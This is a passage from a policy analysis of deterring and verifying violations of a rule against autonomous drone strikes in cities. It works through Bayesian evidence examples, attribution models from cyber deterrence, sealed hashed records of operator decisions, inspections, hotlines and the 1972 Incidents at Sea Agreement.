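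The approach removes some of the benefit of opacity. If B says that it could not have predicted the drone's behaviour among market stalls, A can answer that B should not have released it there. Kwik and Van Engers go further and argue that using fully opaque AI could itself violate the laws of war. They want engineers to study a system's weaknesses during development and pass what they learn to commanders, who have no time to examine an algorithm in battle. They cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody suspected the Americans of doing so on purpose, but one of the main causes was inadequate attention to finding the system's weaknesses during design, which left its operators unaware of them.

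This approach also suits A's rule. If a person must confirm each object inside the ring road, B breaks the rule as soon as its drone attacks an object that nobody has confirmed, even if the software identified it correctly. B therefore can't defend the strike by showing that the software misclassified the van. A needs to know who allowed the autonomous mode in the city, and whether that person meant to allow it there. If an operator had confirmed a real armoured vehicle, and the drone hit the van after jamming cut the link, B would have followed the rule and the strike would have been an accident.

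The main objection is that judging deployment may punish honest error. No weapon is perfectly reliable, and an army can test thoroughly, set sensible limits and still hit a market. After a disaster, any set of tests looks incomplete because it did not include the situation that went wrong. If A punished B anyway, B would have less reason to pay for careful testing. Heller also argues, in Bo's summary, that soldiers already kill civilians by mistake without anyone being held responsible, and that autonomous weapons may make fewer such mistakes. If so, a threat that drove B back to human operators could lead to more deaths.

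Bo replies that the comparison is hard to make because nobody has good figures for human errors in targeting, and that armies too readily call failures of a whole system "mistakes". Both replies are reasonable, but they do not help an army that really was careful. The objection is strongest against strict liability and much weaker if B can defend itself by showing that it had adequate tests and limits. But B would then have to open its records to people it does not trust, and it might prefer to put the sergeant on trial instead. Bo notes that aviation investigators have tended to blame the nearest human operator even when automated systems did most of the flying, and B's ministers would have a strong reason to encourage the same mistake.

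## Deciding whether to respond when the evidence is uncertain

If B keeps its records closed and blames the sergeant, A has to judge the strike on the market from what it can find out. A will rarely be certain, and if it waits until it is, it will let most violations pass. A therefore needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to justify a response. B will try to predict how A applies that rule, so the rule affects what B does before any drone takes off, as well as whom A punishes afterwards.

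### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has reliable statistics on such strikes. The strike counts as deliberate if somebody in B's chain of command knowingly let the drone choose its own target inside the ring road, and as an accident otherwise. A thinks, based on B's past conduct, that 10 percent of such strikes are deliberate.

A then finds a first sign. The drone's radio link went silent before the attack, although A was not jamming it. This happens in 70 percent of deliberate strikes, but also in 20 percent of accidents, because links sometimes fail by themselves. Out of 1,000 strikes, 100 would be deliberate, and 70 of those would follow a silence. The other 900 would be accidents, and 180 of those would follow one. So 70 of the 250 strikes that follow a silence are deliberate, or 28 percent. The silence is three and a half times as common in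 deliberate strikes, but accidents are so much more frequent that most strikes that follow a silence are accidents.

The second sign is an intercepted message in which an officer tells the drone unit not to wait for confirmation. A hears such a message in 60 percent of deliberate strikes. It also hears one in 5 percent of accidents, when the officer may have been talking about open country. That leaves 42 of the 70 deliberate strikes and 9 of the 180 accidents, so the chance that the strike was deliberate rises to 42 in 51, or 82 percent. If A listens for the message and hears nothing, the chance falls to 14 percent.

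The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that among strikes of the same kind, those that show the first sign are no more likely to show the second. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, both reports came from one informant with a grudge against the unit's commander. If 40 percent of the accidents that showed the first sign also showed the second, finding both would raise A's estimate only to 37 percent.

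The starting estimate matters as much. An ally that initially put the chance of a deliberate strike at 2 percent would raise it to only 46 percent after both signs, while an ally that started at 30 percent would raise it to 95 percent. The two could accept all of A's evidence and still disagree about whether B was probably guilty.

### Why punishing accidents weakens the threat

B complies if violating the rule would add more to its expected punishment than it would gain. In the notation used earlier, with *r* and *f* as the chances of punishment after violating and after complying, that means

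(*r* − *f*)*c* > *qb* − *s*.

Economists who study law enforcement use the same condition for ordinary offenders. Let *m* be the chance that a court acquits a guilty person and *w* the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Then *r* is 1 − *m* and *f* is *w*, so *r* − *f* is 1 − *m* − *w*, and a percentage point of either error weakens deterrence by the same amount. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit the economist Ivan Png with emphasising this in 1986. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, examined why it is worth paying to reduce such errors and how the errors affect the best size and probability of a penalty.

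Failing to punish the guilty and punishing the innocent weaken deterrence equally only if people care about the average outcome and not about risk. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another and faced different chances of each error. Both errors led to more stealing, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. Risk aversion can explain the difference, because a thief who is punished still has the loot to soften the penalty, while an innocent person has no such gain. Governments may not behave like the participants, but a minister of B who had given up a useful weapon and suffered an embargo anyway would be in much the same position as an innocent person who is punished.

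Not every wrongful punishment has this effect. In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2004) distinguishes mistakes about what a person did from mistakes about who did it. Someone who decides not to rob a bank may still go to prison for another person's robbery, but they would face the same risk if they robbed the bank, so it does not directly affect their decision. Similarly, if A sometimes blames B for drones that a militia launched, *r* and *f* rise by about the same amount, so the difference between them hardly changes. Mistaking B's own accident for a violation does reduce the difference, because it is a mistake about what B did.

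Lando adds that even mistakes of this kind can sometimes improve behaviour. A driver who fears an inaccurate speed camera may drive well below the limit. B might likewise keep its autonomous drones several kilometres outside the ring road, or give its operators more training, so that A is less likely to mistake an innocent flight for a violation. But if A's evidence is so poor that extra care would not make such a mistake less likely, B has no reason to take it.

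### Three response rules

A could respond to the first sign alone, respond only if it finds both signs, or respond to every incident regardless of the evidence, which is strict liability. To compare these policies, we assume that a violation always causes an incident and that a complying force causes one in a given month with probability *a*.

| A responds to | *r*, if B violates | *f*, if B complies | *r* − *f* when *a* = 0.1 | when *a* = 0.5 | when *a* = 0.9 |
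|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first sign | 0.70 | 0.20*a* | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| Both signs | 0.42 | 0.01*a* | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.411 |
| Every incident | 1 | *a* | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Strict liability punishes every violation, and when accidents are rare it seldom punishes a complying force. With *a* at 0.1, it therefore deters much better than the first-sign rule, which misses three violations in ten. But strict liability also punishes every accident, so it deters less as accidents become more common. When *a* reaches 0.9, B faces certain punishment if it violates the rule and a 90 percent chance of punishment if it complies, so it has little reason to comply. If violating were worth 30 units to B, a penalty of just over 33 would be enough to deter it when *a* is 0.1, but A would have to threaten more than 300 when *a* is 0.9. Under the first-sign rule, 58 would be enough even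 when *a* is 0.9.

Strict liability and the first-sign rule deter equally well when 1 − *a* equals 0.70 − 0.20*a*, which gives *a* = 0.375. Whether a force's *a* is above or below that figure depends heavily on how often it flies. If one permitted flight in a hundred ends in an incident, a force that flies ten missions a month has about a 10 percent chance of at least one incident that month. With 50 missions the chance is 39 percent, and with 230 it is 90 percent. Strict liability could therefore work for an occasional patrol near the city but fail during a siege, even with the same drones and equally careful crews.

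The table understates the case for strict liability, because B can lower *a*. Suppose that better training would reduce it from 0.9 to 0.3. Under strict liability, a complying B would cut its risk of punishment by 60 percentage points. Under the both-signs rule, the same training would cut that risk by only 0.6 of a point, so A's threat would give B almost no reason to pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell similarly point out that drivers have a reason to drive fewer miles if they must pay for all the harm they cause, but not if they are liable only when careless. In a long siege, though, some accidents will happen however well B trains its crews.

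The both-signs rule is hardly affected by accidents, but it misses 58 percent of violations. The first-sign rule deters better in every column, even though under it A would punish B while believing that the strike was probably an accident.

### Deterrence and the probability of guilt

A can deter B better by acting when it thinks a violation is 28 percent likely than by waiting until it thinks one is 82 percent likely, because B makes its decision before the strike. B compares how often A would see the sign if B violated the rule with how often A would see it if B complied. A's initial belief of 10 percent is not part of the condition for deterrence. Kaplow (2015) argues more generally in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* that when a tribunal's purpose is to influence behaviour in advance, the probability that the accused committed the act does not determine how much evidence the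 tribunal should require.

Demougin and Fluet, in *Preponderance of Evidence*, find that the "preponderance of evidence" standard of ordinary civil trials gives people the greatest incentive to take care. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, points out that the result in this literature concerns how probable the evidence would be under each kind of conduct, not whether guilt is more likely than not, which is how lawyers often interpret the standard. If A wanted only to deter, it would respond to any evidence that is more likely to appear when B violates the rule than when it complies. The intercepted message would then be enough without the radio silence. Responding to either sign gives a difference of 0.88 − 0.24*a*, which is larger than under any of the three rules in the table once *a* exceeds about 0.16.

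A also has to consider the risk of punishing B by mistake. With *a* at 0.5, a complying B would face a 10 percent chance of punishment each month under the first-sign rule, compared with 0.5 percent under the both-signs rule. Kaplow's model includes the loss that results when fear of mistaken penalties discourages harmless conduct. B might respond to this risk by withdrawing even the operator-controlled drones that A was willing to tolerate, which would make compliance less attractive.

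Kaplow also suggests demanding stronger evidence and raising the penalty at the same time. At *a* = 0.5, A could get as much deterrence from the both-signs rule as from the first-sign rule by making the penalty about 45 percent heavier, and a complying B's expected punishment would fall by more than 90 percent. A cannot raise the penalty beyond what B will believe, but if A has been planning a six-month embargo, it could probably threaten nine months credibly.

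### When there are several suspects

A may also be unsure who attacked, especially if several armies fly the same drone. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem mathematically, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to strike. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which includes all its evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was responsible, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

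Retaliating against the guilty party brings the defender some benefit, such as disrupting the attack or satisfying its public. If retaliation brings a benefit of *y* and hitting an innocent party brings an extra loss of 1, the defender retaliates when its belief in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. With a benefit of 0.25, it needs to be more than 75 percent sure. An attacker such as B strikes when its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the amount that striking raises its risk of retaliation.

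The defender can make three kinds of error. A false alarm means perceiving an attack when there was none. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent attempt to break into its voter database, which turned out to be a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch. A detection failure means missing a real attack, as when Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking their centrifuges. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team there before discovering that the culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel.

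One surprising result is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose B and a neighbouring state C fly identical drones, and each carries out half of the strikes that A cannot trace, so A puts the chance that B carried out any given one at 50 percent. If C then triples its attacks, that chance falls to 25 percent. A becomes less willing to punish B, so B can attack more safely, and B's attacks in turn make C look less suspicious. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks compared with the others. If everyone attacks twice as often, no one becomes less suspect.

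The same mechanism helps explain why attackers impersonate states with bad reputations. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence had used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible culprit because it had hacked Sony Pictures. If C had a reputation for letting drones choose their own targets, B would have a reason to launch its drones from near C's border.

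### Better evidence that makes things worse

In this model, some improvements in A's evidence weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms always strengthens it. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if A can identify who carried out the newly detected ones, or if A's ability to identify attackers does not change. But deterrence can be stronger when A misses an attack than when A detects it and cannot tell who did it, because unattributed attacks by C make the evidence against B less convincing and do nothing to deter C.

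Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new evidence makes it harder to tell suspects apart. In one of the model's examples, Iran becomes better at noticing Israeli attacks, but many of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident who made the apparently Saudi attacks, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes Iran less sure who made the apparently Israeli attacks too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

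The other way better detection can backfire is by improving evidence that was already good enough to act on. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with a single attacker, North Korea, whose attacks come from recognisable servers. At first the United States sees suspicious traffic after three quarters of attacks, and also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. North Korea attacks on a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a fragment of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea attacked. But when they see the traffic without the code, they are more inclined to suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates less often. As a result, North Korea's rate of attack rises to a third.

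The model concerns who attacked and does not directly cover A's question of whether B's strike was deliberate. We can extend it by treating an accident as a false alarm, because in both cases A sees evidence of a violation that did not happen. The chance of the first sign is then 0.70 after a violation and 0.20*a* otherwise. The fit is imperfect because a false alarm in the model hurts nobody until the defender retaliates, whereas an accident at a market kills people and creates pressure to respond. The model also holds the rate of false alarms constant, while B can cause fewer accidents by taking more care.

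Despite those reservations, the example of the code fragment is a useful warning that a new kind of evidence can make officials less willing to act on older kinds. Suppose A's engineers learn to extract a drone's settings from intact wreckage. A's officials may then hesitate to respond whenever the wreckage is too damaged to read, and dismiss radio recordings they would previously have accepted. B could exploit this by fitting a larger self-destruct charge to its drones. To prevent this, A would have to keep acting on the older kinds of evidence when the new kind was unavailable.

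### Whether A would carry out its threat

The comparison of rules assumed that A does what it says. But after a strike that shows only the first sign, officials at A will know there is a 72 percent chance that it was an accident. If they consider a wrongful punishment twice as bad as a correct one is good, they will want to be at least 67 percent sure of a violation before they punish, so they will find reasons to wait.

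B can foresee this. Suppose violating is worth 30 units to B, the penalty is 60 units, and *a* is 0.5. If B believed that A would respond to the first sign, violating would add 36 units of expected punishment, and B would comply. If B thinks that A will actually wait for both signs, violating adds only about 25 units, and B will send the drones. A has announced the rule that deters better, but B does not believe A will follow it, so B acts as if A had announced the other rule.

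A threat that works makes the problem worse, because deliberate strikes become rarer and a larger share of the remaining incidents are accidents. If A's starting estimate of the probability that a strike was deliberate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the radio silence raises it only to about 7 percent. To keep B deterred, A would have to punish it for strikes that were almost certainly accidents.

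In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender that binds itself in advance retaliates more after at least some signals than one that decides case by case, and every attacker strikes no more often, and usually less. They mention that a government can bind itself by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, or by authorising commanders to respond without asking civilian leaders. A could instead arrange with its embargo partners that restrictions start automatically when agreed evidence appears, and continue unless the partners vote to lift them. Ministers who became reluctant to punish a violation could then no longer avoid it by quietly doing nothing, because they would have to act publicly to stop the restrictions.

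A may do better to commit itself to punishing only some suspicious strikes. In one of the model's examples, there is a weak signal and a strong one. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. The best commitment is to retaliate three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, because the firmer response to the strong signal deters so many attacks that the weak signal is usually a false alarm. The defender also gains more by threatening an opponent whose attacks are easy to identify or who is already close to being deterred, which may not be its most aggressive one. If B's ministers are undecided about autonomous drones and C's are determined to use them, A's threat will achieve more against B.

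A would therefore do best to commit itself to a substantial penalty after seeing both signs, when most officials would consider punishment justified but might still hesitate because of its cost. Committing to the same penalty after the first sign alone would, in theory, deter B better. But A would punish B wrongly in nearly three out of four cases, and its partners would probably leave the embargo after the first mistake was exposed.

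Those partners complicate the decision, because each may have a say in it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* examines how an alliance's voting rules affect the credibility of its threats and the risk of escalation. Suppose three governments judge independently, and each would recognise 70 percent of violations and mistake 20 percent of accidents for violations. If all three must agree, they will punish 34 percent of violations and hardly any accidents. If two are enough, they will punish 78 percent of violations and 10 percent of accidents, which is better on both counts than one government judging alone. Real allies are less independent, since they would mostly be relying on A's evidence. Still, a majority vote would be a better basis for the embargo than giving every partner a veto.

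### Graded responses

A can punish in stages as the evidence grows. When it finds the first sign, it could suspend exports of drone parts for a month and demand an explanation. If the second sign appears, it could turn the suspension into a long embargo and add travel bans. If not, it would let the exports resume.

Suppose B loses 20 units under the suspension and 100 under the full penalty, and *a* is again 0.5. Under the graded policy, violating would add about 45 units to the punishment B expects, compared with 42 if A waited for both signs before responding and 60 if A imposed the full penalty at the first sign. A complying B would expect to lose 2.4 units under the graded policy, 0.5 if A waited for both signs, and 10 if A imposed the full penalty at the first sign.

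The suspension therefore adds little deterrence by itself. Its main advantage is that officials can impose it at 28 percent without feeling that they have condemned an innocent country, and can reverse it if they are wrong. It also gives B a reason to produce evidence quickly. If the drone's log records that an operator confirmed the target, B can end the suspension by releasing the log, unless B considers it too secret to share.

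Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model, adding a more destructive weapon to a defender's arsenal always improves deterrence, while adding a less destructive one can weaken it. This is because the defender may use the milder weapon in cases where it would otherwise have used the stronger one. The model leaves out other objections to destructive weapons, such as the risk of making their use seem normal. A's suspension could weaken deterrence in the same way. If A's ministers extended it month after month even when they had both signs, B would lose only 12 units on average by violating, and would accept that loss. A can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand that the suspension will end on a fixed date, either in release or in the full penalty.

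A should also respond more severely to more serious violations, so that B still has a reason not to commit a worse violation after a minor one. Polinsky and Shavell call this effect marginal deterrence, and give the example of a kidnapper, who has less reason to spare the victim if kidnapping alone carries the maximum sentence. If A cut off all trade with B over one autonomous drone inside the ring road, B would lose nothing more by sending fifty. But if A makes the penalty for one drone very small to leave room for heavier penalties, it may not deter B from sending the first.

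Repeated incidents also justify a stronger response because they provide more evidence. Three silent strikes in a row would raise A's estimate from 10 percent to 83 percent, about as much as both signs together would after one strike. This assumes that the strikes were either all deliberate or all accidents, and that the silences were independent. A faulty batch of radios could make all three drones fall silent, so A would need to check whether they came from the same factory. A would also have to count strikes in which the link stayed open, because if it counted only the silent ones, a long series of accidents would eventually look deliberate.

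### Announcing the standard of proof

A could publish the standard of evidence it will apply. Partners could then check whether A had met the standard, which would make the automatic embargo easier to operate and make it harder for A to invent a violation when it wanted to punish B for something else. A published standard would also protect B when an accident caused public outrage. After a strike that killed a hundred people, A's ministers could cite the standard to explain why they were not yet imposing the full penalty.

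Baliga drew a similar conclusion about cyberattacks in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). He thought a defender should react very strongly once the evidence meets its standard of proof, but might want to back off when the evidence is noisy. Otherwise, someone who wanted to start a war between the United States and China could launch an attack that looked Chinese and provoke the United States into retaliating.

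The standard should name the kind of evidence required rather than a probability, such as "more likely than not". Under a probability standard, governments that start from different estimates of B's character would reach different answers from the same evidence, as the allies who began at 2 and 30 percent did. A might instead promise to impose the full penalty only if two independent kinds of evidence indicated that B had let a drone choose its own target, and if A's partners had examined at least one of them. Officials could still argue about whether two pieces of evidence were independent, but they would not first have to agree on how untrustworthy B was.

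But if A announced that it relied on radio silence, B could have its drones keep transmitting video that nobody watched, and the first sign might appear in only 30 percent of deliberate strikes instead of 70. Under the first-sign rule, with *a* at 0.5, the difference between *r* and *f* would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, and A would need to triple the penalty to compensate. A should therefore publish how much evidence it requires without revealing how it collects it, although partners who must take its methods on trust will be harder to persuade.

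A might be tempted to exaggerate what it can detect. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a related bluff, in which a defender signals an ability to retaliate that the attacker cannot check. In some outcomes of their model the signals deter attacks, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into more of them. That might suit a defender who wanted an excuse to strike back, but A wants to keep drones away from a market. If A claimed that it could always recognise the autonomous mode, and then failed to respond to a strike that B knew to be deliberate, B would learn that the claim was false.

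## Agreements that make violations easier to identify

A could ask B to help produce the evidence instead of bluffing about what it can detect. B has a reason to agree, because it suffers when A mistakes an accident for a violation. Rival governments have made such arrangements for their navies and nuclear weapons. Each of the six measures below reduces a different error, requires B to give up some secrecy, and leaves B a way to cheat.

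| Measure | Error it mainly reduces | What it exposes | How B could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed record of each attack | Taking a permitted strike for an autonomous one | Number and timing of attacks; later, what operators saw | Stage the record, or fly unregistered drones |
| Inspection after an incident | Taking a malfunction for an order | Software, test results, unit procedures | Replace the software before inspectors arrive |
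| Notice of tests | Taking a test for a violation | Where and when B tests | Call an attack a test |
| Hotline | Taking a loss of control for an attack | Very little | Lie, or not answer |
| Rules for encounters | Taking a clumsy manoeuvre for a hostile one | How B's craft behave at close range | Harass A without quite breaking the rules |
| Standing fact-finding body | Blaming the wrong actor | Whatever investigators see and hear | Refuse access and wait |

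### Sealed records of human decisions

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes how an army could prove that a person had controlled an attack. It accepts that nobody can verify in advance that a drone's software lacks an autonomous option, so it proposes checking each attack afterwards.

Under the proposal, the operator's console stores the video and other data the operator saw and the commands the console received. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The record also contains codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key needed to operate the weapon. The state keeps the primary record, which is the part from just before the operator selects the target until the order to attack.

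The console then computes a hash of the record, which is a short code, typically 64 characters however long the record is, that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record, or in practice construct a different record with the same hash. A device whose design is public, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", stores the hash with the time of the order. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record and the organisation computes the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the glass box stored the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the state has fixed its account of the attack without revealing it.

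A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's data. The console also sends the weapon its code, as evidence that the two were in contact at the time. If the console's time stamp is later than the weapon's, the operator's command cannot have caused the attack.

This would have shown whether an operator had confirmed a target before the market strike, which A's investigators could not tell from the wreckage. If an operator had confirmed an armoured vehicle and jamming had then cut the link, B could produce a sealed record of the confirmation. If the drone had chosen the van by itself, B would have no confirmation to produce. If the record started early enough, it could also show how long the operator had looked at the picture before approving the attack.

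Records made at the time can also correct what people sincerely remember. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) discusses the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's data tapes showed that it had been climbing.

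### What a matching hash cannot prove

A matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged. B could film an operator pretending to select a target on old video while the drone chose its own. Investigators could catch a crude fake by comparing the footage with the place the drone hit, but a careful fake would be harder to detect. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and an operator could lend a colleague the key. A hash also cannot show that the operator understood the picture or felt free to refuse.

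The timing of the commitment also matters. If B could hold back the code until it heard that the strike had killed civilians, it could first write a record that favored itself. So the glass box has to be tamper-proof until the next inspection, or send its codes out of B's reach within minutes.

B could also send drones without glass boxes. The proposal would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, so an unregistered drone would itself be evidence of a violation. But someone would have to recover enough of the drone to tell that it was unregistered, and if it left no usable wreckage, B could say that it belonged to someone else.

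This scheme compromises secrecy less than most inspections do. Gubrud and Altmann say that someone who stole the database would get only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show how many attacks B made and when. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest that a state could reveal only selected details of a record. This would not work with a single hash for the whole record, because the organisation needs every bit to recompute the hash. Engineers would have to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately, so that B could release the commands while keeping the video secret.

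Even an imperfect system of records could strengthen deterrence considerably. Suppose A treats every incident inside the ring road as a violation unless B produces a valid record of human confirmation. In this invented example, B can produce one after 90 percent of its accidents and can fake one for 15 percent of its violations. The chance of punishment after violating, *r*, is then 0.85. The chance after complying, *f*, is a tenth of *a*, the monthly chance of an accident. When *a* is 0.9, *r* − *f* is 0.76, compared with 0.10 under strict liability without records. If violating is worth 30 units to B, a penalty of about 40 is enough to deter it, instead of more than 300. But if B could fake records for half of its violations, *r* − *f* would fall to 0.41, and A would do no better than it did by waiting for both signs.

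### Can anyone verify a ban on autonomous weapons?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical means. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) replied that states can verify compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons by checking attacks rather than weapons. An international organisation would request the original records of some attacks, chosen at random or because somebody had raised a doubt. It would do so once the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which Altmann expects to take months but not much more than a year. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

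Sceptics object that an army can change software after an inspection. Altmann agrees, and adds that armies would consider an inspection of their control software much too intrusive. Tom Shugart, a former US Navy officer, reaches a similar conclusion in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He writes that rivals can readily verify such things as an uncrewed craft's position, speed, markings and, in some cases, weapons, but not whether a person or a computer is controlling it.

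The objection rules out certifying a drone as harmless, but it is much weaker against a system of records. If B installs autonomous software the day after an inspection, it still has no operator's confirmation for the attacks that follow, so it has to forge one each time and keep the forgery consistent with the damage, the time stamps and anything A has intercepted. The same technique could cover the software. If the drone stored a hash of its software before take-off, B could not later pass off a compliant version as the one that flew, although investigators would still have to trust the device that computed the hash.

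The scheme is weakest with drones that destroy themselves in an attack, which is the kind B flies. Altmann suggests such a drone should send its data to the control station before it hits, so that the station can store both hashes. But jamming could block the transmission, and B could then blame jamming for every gap. A's own records of its jamming would help test that claim. Altmann says engineers still need to work out rules for these weapons and systematically study possible methods of cheating.

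The delay is also awkward for A, because its partners will not keep exports suspended for a year while they wait for a record. But B can release the record sooner, and the suspension gives it a reason to. A should ask only for a sealed record of the disputed strike and let a neutral laboratory examine it, so that A's own engineers never see B's video.

### Inspection after an incident

A record of one attack would not be enough to show whether the software regularly mistakes vans for armoured vehicles, or whether a commander told the unit to use the autonomous mode. To find out, investigators would have to examine other drones from the same unit, read the test reports and interview the crew. B would be reluctant to reveal so much about its drones.

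States have accepted intrusive inspections of more dangerous weapons than these. The United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases and let each other's inspectors in, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, but several in their weaker predecessors. The early system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system.

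Baker's lessons for AI are about training models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, so the lessons apply only loosely to a drone with a small processor. But the failure in Iraq suggests a risk for A, because if inspectors visit only registered drone units, B could keep its autonomous drones in an unregistered one. An agreement should therefore let inspectors follow a tip to any launch site near the city.

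### Notices and hotlines

Advance notice helps with activities that only look like violations. If B tests an autonomous drone on an empty range near the ring road, A's sensors may record a silent radio link and a drone attacking a target. A notice two days earlier would explain both. A would also know when to listen, and might learn from the test how to recognise the autonomous mode. B would probably give notice only of tests it could not hide. The two sides should agree that a notice never excuses a flight inside the ring road. Otherwise, B could announce a test before every attack.

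A hotline can do the same for events that nobody planned. Shoker and colleagues, reporting on a 2023 workshop organised by the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, suggest that hotlines could help states establish who or what had caused an escalation. In B's case the timing of the call would matter more than its content. An apology after the strike would be easy to make and could be false. But if B called before the strike to report that it had lost control of a drone heading for the market, A could warn the city or shoot the drone down, so a government that wanted the attack to succeed would be less likely to call.

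Governments do not always answer calls during a crisis. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite several explanations, including that Chinese officers thought such contacts made American behaviour seem normal, and that nobody wanted to carry the message. Shugart thinks that China treats military contacts as a reward for good relations, so they may be unavailable when relations are worst. The two countries agreed to reopen military talks that November. A could make a refusal less likely by arranging a short weekly call, so that answering during a crisis would not look like a concession.

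### Rules for encounters between autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for aircraft and ships. States would agree on how their autonomous craft should behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through their militaries when something went wrong, possibly over a hotline. Other states could check compliance without seeing the code, as they could with a rule that keeps one state's uncrewed ships 500 metres from another's patrol boats.

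Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that states have no interest in breaking. For example, every country could announce that its autonomous ships would fire only if fired on first. Anyone who did not want a fight would then leave them alone. But they also describe a rule that became too dangerous to follow. The old law on capturing merchant ships would have required submarines in the First World War to surface, which exposed them to attack, so countries turned to unrestricted submarine warfare.

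Another option is to mark autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals. Observers can't see the code that controls a craft, so a state could display any marking it liked, and the scheme would work only if states had strong reasons to be truthful. State B has a strong reason to lie, because marking an autonomous drone as operator-controlled would make a violation look like an accident.

Their proposal is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides had made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow four years later. According to the FAS summary, it forbids each navy to simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges.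 The navies normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review compliance.

The agreement sets no minimum distances. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the two sides could agree only because the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct and a promise to discuss distances later. Vague rules can lead to disputes, which the two navies discussed at annual meetings.

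The meetings were most useful when relations were bad. US Navy officers were still meeting their Russian counterparts in 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a case from April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. While the USS Harlan County was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, the Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, followed by two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress and that postponing it would let the Soviets claim a breach. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later.

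In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This record is encouraging, but Lehman was describing his own navy's agreement, and better relations in the 1970s may have contributed to the decline. Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in 1988. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz says that the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

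The agreement may also have worked partly because the ships had crews. A captain who misjudged a manoeuvre could kill sailors on both sides, so both navies wanted their captains to keep their distance. A collision with an uncrewed boat endangers fewer people, so captains have less reason to avoid one. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. Shugart doubts that such agreements would have prevented this, because they help states avoid accidents but cannot stop a state that means to cause an incident.

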